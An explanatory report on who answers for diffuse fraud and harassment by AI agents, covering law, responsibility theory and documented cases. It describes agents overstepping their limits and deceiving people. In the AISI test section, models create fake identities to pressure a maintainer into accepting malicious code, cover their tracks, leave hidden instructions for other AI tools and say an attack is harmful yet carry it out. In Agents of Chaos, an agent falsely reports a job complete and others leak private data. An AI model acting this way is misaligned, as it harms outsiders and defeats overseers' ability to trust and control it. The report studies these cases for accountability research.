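# Accountability for small, widespread harms caused by many AI agents

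## Small harms, many agents, and the question of who answers

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account, program code or a payment service. While a chatbot can describe a hotel, an agent can open the booking sites, choose a room and pay for it. According to *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European technology-policy think tank Interface, agents differ from earlier assistants such as Siri because they can work with less supervision and nobody programs their route to a goal in advance. The same features let an agent send a false invoice, pester a stranger or push up a price, and let thousands of copies do it at once. Each such act is far too small to count as a disaster, but lawyers, philosophers and policy researchers disagree about who should answer for these acts when there are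 very many of them.

Surveys give some idea of how common agents have become, but they count companies, and one company can run thousands of agents. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 25 August 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. In a survey by Genpact, a company that sells business services, 79 percent of respondents reported agents in production, but only 20 percent used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 13 November 2026). "In production" is a lower bar than "scaling", which probably explains part of the difference between the two surveys. Surveys also miss people who run agents for fraud.

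### The parties around one agent

Suppose a small firm sets an agent to collect unpaid bills. The developer is the company that trained the underlying AI model. The vendor, often the same company, runs that model for paying accounts and keeps the logs. The firm is the operator, because it set up the agent and let it act. In law it would also be the principal, the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent's emails and payment requests pass through intermediaries, which here are an email host and a bank but could also include a telephone carrier or an online platform. The victim might be a pensioner who pays $2,000 on a bill she never owed.

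Real chains are often longer. Interface points out that different companies may collect the data, train the model, adapt it, and write the software that connects it to its tools (the "scaffolding"). The agent may also pass parts of its task to other agents or to people.

Each party in this chain knows only part of what happened. The developer knows what the model can do but not what this firm asked it to do. The vendor's logs record the firm's requests but may not show what happened to the pensioner. Her bank sees a payment that looks like any other. The firm knows its own instructions but may never have read the emails, and the pensioner has only one of them. If the firm had run an openly released model on its own computers, there would be no outside vendor and no outside logs.

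### Harm below the catastrophe threshold

Diffuse harm is spread over many acts, agents or victims, so each part is small though the total may be large. The best-known American state laws on advanced AI instead attach duties to risks above a catastrophe threshold, the level of deaths or damage at which a law or a company's safety framework treats an AI risk as catastrophic.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

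The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. The Californian text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or lead to over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches the Californian definition on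 all these points.

The damage must come from a single incident. Both laws can cover fraud, because they count "theft by false pretense" as theft. But ordinary fraud falls outside them because each incident is too small.

Both states' bills had wider wording at some stage. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of SB 53 covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The New York version in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, and had no single-incident condition. Neither final law defines "incident" on its own, so a lawyer could argue that one operator's campaign of identical frauds is one incident. But California dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" from its text,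 which would probably weaken that argument.

If a million agents each cause one loss of $2,000, the losses total $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold, but each loss is only one 500,000th of it. If a thousand operators run a thousand agents each, each operator could be held responsible for at most $2 million, or one five-hundredth of the threshold. A single operator would need more than 500,000 of these agents before it was worth arguing that their losses were one big incident. Harassment doesn't count unless it ends in death, serious injury or loss of property, and in New York a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property.

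Even crossing the threshold would do little for the pensioner. The laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims cannot sue under the Act. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they don't apply to a fraud run on a smaller model, however large the fraud.

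Legislators deliberately wrote these laws for rare, very large events, and New York's expressly leaves rights and remedies under other law intact. Incident reports under these laws will therefore not show how much diffuse harm there is. Data is already limited. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented but finds little systematic data on their prevalence and severity. Whether small harms can accumulate into a large one, or give warning of one, is a separate dispute.

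### Four sources of harm

The pensioner's $2,000 could have gone missing in four quite different ways.

- A malicious operator set up the agent to defraud people.
- A careless operator told the agent to collect as much as it could and never checked the bills.
- The agent acted against its operator's wishes. The firm had forbidden false claims, and the agent made them anyway because they got bills paid.
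- Agents that each behaved acceptably interacted badly. The firm's agent sent out an estimate, and the pensioner's own agent, which settles anything from a known address, paid it as a bill.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories cover the fraudster and the disobedient agent, and roughly cover bad interactions. Carelessness doesn't clearly fit any of them, and listing it separately is useful because much of accident law concerns it.

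An outsider may be unable to tell the four apart. The pensioner's email would read the same whether the firm planned the fraud or failed to notice it. There was similar doubt about the Matplotlib case, in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is the broadest of several meanings of "answering" for a harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes four senses of responsibility: being a cause of what happened, holding a role with duties attached, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. It counts an actor as a cause if the actor's contribution was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By this broad test, the agent,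 the firm, the vendor and the bank all helped cause the pensioner's loss.

Knowing that an AI agent caused a loss settles very little about who answers for it. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for blame or liability but never sufficient. They add that vicarious liability, where one party is liable for a wrong done by another who acts for it, complicates even the claim that causation is necessary. They also take the standard position that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, so on their account an agent can cause a loss without being liable or to blame for it. A legislature could grant AI systems legal personhood, but it could hardly make them moral agents.

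*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes explanations to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgment and possibly impose sanctions. Applying this definition requires settling who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

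Most discussion of AI agents is about who should answer for harm, but when harm is diffuse, it is just as hard to establish whom they should answer to. A ministry that fails spectacularly may face a parliamentary committee, but a pensioner who has lost $2,000 cannot summon anybody, and the other 999,999 victims do not know about her. Cooper and colleagues allow lawyers, journalists, public agencies and advocacy groups to serve as the forum that demands answers on behalf of those harmed. For small losses, this is usually the only kind of forum available, and it depends on someone noticing the pattern.

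Liability, the narrowest of the three ideas, is a legal duty to remedy a harm, usually with money. In tort law, which compensates people for injuries even where no contract exists, Interface distinguishes three steps. The claimant identifies a harm, shows that a particular actor was responsible for it, and proves that reasonable care could have prevented it. Strict liability removes the last step, so a defendant may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution.

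A party can be liable without anyone thinking it did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cautions against the common habit of equating responsibility with liability, and diffuse harm shows why. A compensation fund that repaid every victim of a widespread fraud would cover all the losses but leave the fraudster free to continue.

### Many hands

With so many parties in the chain, each can blame another. Thompson (1980) gave the classic account of this "problem of many hands" in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, making it hard to hold any of them morally responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) restates the problem and gives two conditions for holding a person responsible: the person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under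 compulsion.

Excuses usually deny that one of these tests is met. A familiar one is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". A vendor whose model was used for fraud might say this if the fraudster could easily have rented a different one. Thompson answers that an excuse which clears one party also clears every possible substitute, leaving nobody responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause of a harm if, with no other sufficient act present, the harm would not have happened without it. The vendor's excuse fails on causation, although the vendor may still plead that it did not know.

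The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, recount that she found it inside software companies, between teams of engineers, between programs that rely on one another, and between software and hardware. She listed three more barriers to accountability: developers who dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs", companies that own software while disclaiming liability for it, and people who blame the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

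Machine learning has since increased the number of people who contribute to a harm, because companies build their products on models that other companies trained. Interface expects the number to grow further as agents delegate to other agents. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms, but they were considering the stages by which organisations build and deploy a model. Tracing an act through agents that belong to several strangers, some of whom want to stay hidden, is harder.

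Thompson's remedy is what he calls design responsibility. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from faults in the structure. They then appoint named, independent and well-informed overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If it fails again, everyone knows whom to blame. This suits an oil company or an intelligence service, but it fits a million separately launched agents much less well, because they form no organisation and nobody has the authority to redesign the whole system. The nearest candidates for overseer are vendors, payment networks and regulators, each of which has some control over part of the traffic.

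### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, there are too many candidates for responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with machines that learn, there may be none. It starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine runs as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a flaw.

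A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer can reply that nobody could have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings during use. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society bears the cost collectively, partly through taxes and insurance. But the victim of an uninsured $2,000 loss has to bear it alone.

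The argument requires less foresight than it seems to. Thompson holds that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, provided the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The same goes for the firm with the billing agent, which can expect some of its ten thousand unread bills to be false even though it cannot tell which. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be held responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

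That leaves a smaller gap in responsibility. A malicious operator intended the harm, so the only difficulty is finding that person, and a careless operator should have foreseen it. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents act against careful operators' wishes or cause harm only in combination. Even then, the gap is primarily moral, because a legislature can impose strict liability and specify who must pay.

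### Four views

Some argue that existing law is enough, because there is a person or company behind every agent and fraud, negligence and consumer protection law already applies to them. Others argue that agents must first be identifiable, because a court cannot apply any rule until someone has linked the act to an agent and the agent to its operator. A third group wants developers and vendors to pay, because they are few, have money and can change how the models behave. The most radical proposal would make agents themselves legally responsible, with duties and perhaps assets of their own.

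## Fraud and harassment carried out by AI agents

The case for each of these views depends partly on what causes the harm. If fraudsters cause nearly all of it, criminal law already covers their conduct, and the hard part is catching them. If agents often act against the wishes of careful operators, there is more reason to hold the developers who trained the models responsible. The evidence so far is patchy. It includes a national count of complaints, a prosecution over fake music streams, one well-documented attack on a volunteer programmer, and experiments in which agents misbehaved.

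### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public, and its annual report for 2025 was the first to count AI separately. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with reported losses of more than $893 million. These made up 2.2 percent of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received that year and 4.3 percent of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

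The FBI counted complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so its figure depends on what victims knew and wrote down and is not a count of frauds by AI agents. Victims don't see the software that produced a call or an email. A family phoned by a criminal using a cloned voice may work out that the voice was fake and mention AI, but if an agent sends out ten thousand false invoices in flawless English, the people who pay them may never suspect it. The FBI warned that the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

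Complaints could also overstate the use of AI. Victims of a fake investment fund that claims to trade with AI would mention AI in their complaints, even if the fraudsters used none. When AI was involved, victims can't tell whether a person used a chatbot to polish a script or left an agent to run the whole fraud, though the vendor's logs might show which happened.

The average AI-related complaint to IC3 involved a loss of about $40,000, close to the average for fraud complaints generally. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 fraud complaints with losses of more than $17.7 billion, or about $39,000 each. The average for all complaints was lower, at about $21,000, but many of those weren't about fraud, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes frauds bigger. iTnews gives $632 million in AI-related losses from investment scams,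 which is 71 percent of the AI total.

All these averages are far above the pensioner's $2,000. Somebody who has lost $40,000 is more likely to file a report with the FBI than somebody who has lost $20, so complaint figures capture large individual losses better than diffuse harm. IC3 puts losses from non-payment and non-delivery, probably the category closest to everyday cheating over small purchases, at $503 million, or 2.4 percent of the total. The pensioner's age is typical. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, more than a third of the total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

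Nearly all of these complaints would fall under the first of the four sources of harm, the malicious operator, because people go to the FBI when they think a criminal has cheated them. Some may be about careless firms instead, but few investigators have time to find out which ones when the loss is only $2,000.

### Streaming fraud

Streaming fraud can take millions of dollars without causing any single victim a noticeable loss, whereas a defrauded pensioner at least knows that her money is gone.

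Music services generally pay artists and other rights holders from a shared pool, in proportion to how often people play their songs. Suppose a pool of $1 billion covers 250 billion plays, so each play earns 0.4 cents. If a fraudster adds a billion fake plays of worthless songs, the same pool has to cover 251 billion plays, and the fraudster collects almost $4 million. A musician with a million genuine plays receives $3,984 instead of $4,000. She would be unlikely to notice the missing $16, and if she did, she would have no reason to blame fraud.

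Michael Smith of North Carolina ran a scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*, he generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and used automated programs to play them billions of times. Having so many songs helped hide the fraud. Tampa Free Press' *From North Carolina To New York* explains that a single fake hit could have set off the platforms' fraud alerts. A billion plays would make one song a worldwide success, but spread over 200,000 songs they come to only 5,000 plays each.

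Federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith with wire fraud and money laundering in September 2024, according to the trade publication Complete Music Update. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reported that Judge John Koeltl set the sentencing for 29 July. If "billions" means at least two billion plays, the forfeiture is at most about 0.4 cents a play.

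The source of harm in Smith's case is unusually clear, because a malicious operator has admitted to it. Whether the case involved AI agents is less clear. AI made the songs, but the programs that played them didn't need to plan anything, and the scheme began years before today's kind of agents existed. The case is better evidence of how thinly a fraud can be spread than of what agents do. An agent could now do much of the remaining work, such as opening accounts and varying the listening patterns to look human.

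Prosecutors could add up the fractions of a cent because one man had collected them all. If a thousand people had each run a scheme a thousandth of the size, each would have made about $8,000 over seven years, and federal prosecutors would have been unlikely to pursue any of them.

### The Matplotlib case

The best-documented case of harassment by an AI agent is that of Scott Shambaugh, who described it in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which programmers download about 130 million times a month. Outsiders can propose changes to the code, and maintainers decide whether to accept them.

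Matplotlib's maintainers had been struggling with many poor contributions written with AI, so they required that a human be involved in any new code and be able to show that they understand it. Until shortly before the incident, the problem was mostly people pasting in chatbot output. Then OpenClaw was released. It is free software that connects a model of the user's choice to tools, messaging and a lasting memory, so that it can run as an agent on the user's own computer. After that, Shambaugh began to see agents contributing with no person apparently involved.

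The programmer Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 an AI agent with the account name "crabby-rathbun" proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written up the task himself, and he later said that this took him longer than making the change would have. The task was meant to give beginners something to learn from, so an agent's contribution had no value even if the code worked. Shambaugh closed the request and regarded doing so as routine.

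The agent, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written and published, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The post's URL is dated 11 February. Shambaugh described the post as an angry attack on his character, meant to shame him into accepting the code. He added in a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the maintainers had since decided against the change on technical grounds, so they would not have accepted it from anybody.

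Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the attack did some damage. The technology site Ars Technica then caused a second harm by publishing made-up quotations from Shambaugh in its coverage of the story. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Responsibility for this second harm is much easier to assign, because Ars Technica is a known publisher with a duty to check its quotations.

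Nobody knew at first who was behind the agent. Shambaugh suggested that a person might have told it to write the attack or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or that the agent might have written the attack unprompted, based on the file that defines its personality. OpenClaw calls this file the "soul" document, and both the operator and the agent can edit it. The default version contains instructions such as "have opinions", and an agent that treated a rejection as an attack on its purpose might well follow them by writing an indignant article.

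Shambaugh thought it hardly mattered whether a person had ordered the article about him or an agent had written it unprompted, since either way one person with a hundred untraceable agents could now harass thousands. A commenter on his post thought it much more likely that a human had wanted to punish him, and argued that blurring the distinction lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error. The commenter has the better argument about who should be held responsible. Courts have dealt for centuries with people who order defamatory articles, whereas someone who merely left an agent running may have been careless at most.

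The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also reported switching between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. According to The Decoder, the operator denied commissioning the attack or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

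By the operator's account, the agent acted against the operator's wishes, or at least without being told to. But the operator was also careless, letting the agent publish anything it wrote about real people and keeping it running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh noted that the operator never explained why. If the operator lied about the instructions, the case belongs with the malicious ones. Because the operator is anonymous, outsiders have only the operator's word about what the instructions were.

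Shambaugh called it the first case of its kind, but the physician Adam Schiavi wrote in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that it may only have been the first to capture public attention. Most targets of harassment do not run a widely read blog, and few would have had a public record of the code request to prove the order of events.

### Fake accounts in a government test

Five months later, another agent pressured another volunteer maintainer. This time the operator was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and it had full records of the agent's instructions and actions.

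AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking skill in which AI models had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

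In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. None of this worked. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

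AISI wasn't watching the runs as they happened. Its security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it started, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

Such acts are harder to trace when agents share accounts. An agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same challenge to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. An investigator who had only the account name could easily blame one agent for what another had done.

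AISI did not instruct the agents to deceive anybody, which makes this the clearest example of the third source of harm, an agent acting against its operator's wishes. AISI still accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models trained by their developers to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also wrongly implied that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. Impossible tasks may lead an agent to break rules, but they can't fully explain what happened, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

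Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October as AISI's follow-up. The review confirms that the actions in the nine runs affected real people and organisations, and notes that the filters AISI had switched off are in place on Anthropic's generally released models. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

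### Did the model mistake real people for fictional ones?

One possible and fairly innocent explanation for the fake accounts is that Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as a character the testers had invented. It was taking part in an exercise, and in its written reasoning it called its targets "personas".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some samples, they let the model continue its task, with software simulating the internet so that it couldn't hurt anyone. In others, they asked the model directly about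 the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers inserted a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Ignorance therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found pointed towards a simulated maintainer.

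Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often noted that it might be in a test. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

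This makes an obvious safety check, asking the agent how it would behave, less reliable for an ordinary operator. The firm with the billing agent might ask whether it would ever send a false bill, be told no, and still end up sending false bills. Having asked would be weak evidence that the firm had taken reasonable care.

These tests don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI stressed that nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It has evidence that the problem extends beyond one developer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this newer OpenAI model attempted such attacks more often than its two predecessors, again with the filters off. AISI also listed several other incidents in which models exceeded their permitted limits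 during security tests, including OpenAI's incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Hacking tests differ greatly from the office work that most operators want from an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting somewhat closer to that work. The study used six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, a lasting memory and control of its own virtual machine. The agents used email and the chat service Discord to communicate with their owners, other people and sometimes one another. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

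Researchers testing AI agents recorded at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies. Many of the failures happened because the agents did what strangers asked. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent named Ash, claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. He then asked for the contents and received the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

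Other agents caused trouble while apparently trying to help. A researcher asked the agent Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup after the researcher approved a drastic option. Its owner could no longer use the account through the agent, and the secret remained in the mailbox on the email company's server. In another case, Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and then exploited the agent's apologies to extract larger and larger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the chat server.

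Waste was also common. A researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. When given a simple request to monitor a file, one agent started two background programs that would never stop, then reported that the job was complete. The owner bears these costs, and each is small, but across a million agents they could add up to a great deal of wasted computing time.

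The agents did resist some attacks. They refused to help forge the sender of an email, for instance, and recognised one attempt at manipulation. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures were possible, which takes only one example of each, and they make no claim about how often agents fail. The software was at an early stage, and humans prompted most of what the agents did.

Their results expose a weakness in the fourfold division of sources, which attributes any malice to the operator. Here a hostile stranger exploited somebody else's agent, and the owner is more like a person who left a car unlocked than a thief. Shapira and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether responsibility for a leak lies with the person who requested the data or with whoever created an agent without adequate safeguards.

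In a small example of agents interacting badly, Ash described the deleted secret on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, although the owner of the secret had approved the deletion. A person may have prompted the accusing agent. If nobody did, the interaction between two agents led to a false public accusation of a crime, and the accused could have been a person instead of an agent.

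### Which source does the most harm?

The table sorts the cases by their most likely source.

| Case | Most likely source | Measured harm | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Malicious operators | $893 million | Whether agents were involved |
| Smith's streaming fraud | Malicious operator | $8.1 million forfeited | Simple programs, not agents, may have played the songs |
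| Matplotlib | Agent acting without its operator's approval, plus carelessness | Damage to one man's reputation | Only an anonymous operator's word |
| AISI's test | Agent acting against its operator's wishes, plus a permissive set-up | None found | How agents behave with filters on |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Careless set-up that strangers exploited | Leaks and lost data in a laboratory | How often this happens elsewhere |

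Malicious operators account for nearly all recorded losses, but the way these records are collected makes that almost inevitable. Victims complain to the FBI about criminals, and prosecutors charge people whose intent they think they can prove. If a careless firm's agent sends a false bill, the customer may get a refund, fail to notice, or report it as fraud. None of these outcomes is recorded as a loss from carelessness, because no one counts such losses.

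The good evidence about disobedient agents comes from laboratories, where researchers know what they asked for and can recognise disobedience. Outside the laboratory, investigators would need the operator's instructions to tell whether an agent had disobeyed. A fraudster has an incentive to blame the agent, and an honest operator may have kept no record of the instructions.

Bad interactions between agents are the hardest to see. If pricing agents keep a product slightly more expensive than it would otherwise be, shoppers receive no suspicious message and have nothing to report. Almost no such cases are on record, but this is very weak evidence that they are rare.

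Only AISI's test yields a rate, ten runs in 122. Multiplying that rate by the number of agents in use would be a mistake, because it applies to difficult hacking tasks with the filters off. A useful estimate would require a random sample of ordinary agent runs, with the operator's instructions, the agent's actions and the effect on outsiders for each. Vendors' logs could supply at most the first two. For harassment, even a list of known cases is hard to find. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples.

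## The view that existing law on people and companies is enough

The simplest view is that using an AI agent does not change who is responsible for a harm. A company that deceives or pesters people is responsible whether it uses letters, a call centre or software, so existing law only needs to be enforced. Some supporters of this view regard an agent as a tool, like a van, whose owner is responsible for using it badly. Others compare it to an unreliable servant, whose master is responsible for what the servant does. The two comparisons usually lead to the same result, but an operator who has been careful may be responsible under the second and not the first.

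Suppose a company that sells meal boxes by subscription sets up an agent to win back people who cancel, and gives it customer records, email and text messaging. At first the agent sends each person one polite offer. Over several weeks it starts doing whatever keeps people paying. A nurse who has cancelled gets forty messages in nine days, including one sent to her work address, one falsely warning that cancelling will damage her credit rating, and one offering her half price for life. Nobody at the company told the agent to do any of this. Unlike the victims of an anonymous agent, the nurse knows which company to blame.

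### The company's own words

Direct liability means that the company is legally responsible for the messages as its own acts, whether or not an employee wrote them. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries Google's search engine generates in reply to a query. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that an overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names.

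The headnotes published with LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) treat the AI Overviews as Google's own content, so Google cannot use the legal protections for hosts and search engines. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the court reached this view because the overviews were newly worded text, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left victims without any remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the facts themselves.

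The court forbade Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The ruling is an interim injunction from a regional court, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). An overview is also not an agent, since it only produces text. But the reasoning applies easily to the false warning about the nurse's credit rating, which the company's own software wrote and sent.

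The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against AI-assisted fraud and should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). In September he warned that the humans responsible for "rogue" AI would have to answer for it (WCBM, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, concludes that consumer protection liability covers what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not extend as far.

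Ferguson has been more cautious about companies that only supply a tool. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson thought the FTC was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. That reasoning does not excuse the meal-box company, because it chose the agent's task and the messages went out in its name. A chairman's remarks do not bind a court, but they matter for diffuse harm because the FTC can act for thousands of customers who would never sue on their own.

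Harassment is harder to deal with than deception. Many laws on threats and harassment depend on what the harasser meant or knew, and nobody at the company meant to frighten the nurse. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two solutions. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intentions and hold the people behind the program to an objective standard of conduct, usually reasonable care. Courts already do both with human beings. In contract law, for instance, a party's intention is whatever a reasonable person would have taken it to be.

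Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, also explain why some laws require proof of a state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant understood that he was putting people in fear. Without that rule, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of being prosecuted by mistake. Software has no freedom of speech and cannot be scared into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. This is a good argument for changing how courts read such laws. Until they do, the intent requirement in some harassment statutes remains an obstacle, and it can be an even bigger one in market manipulation cases.

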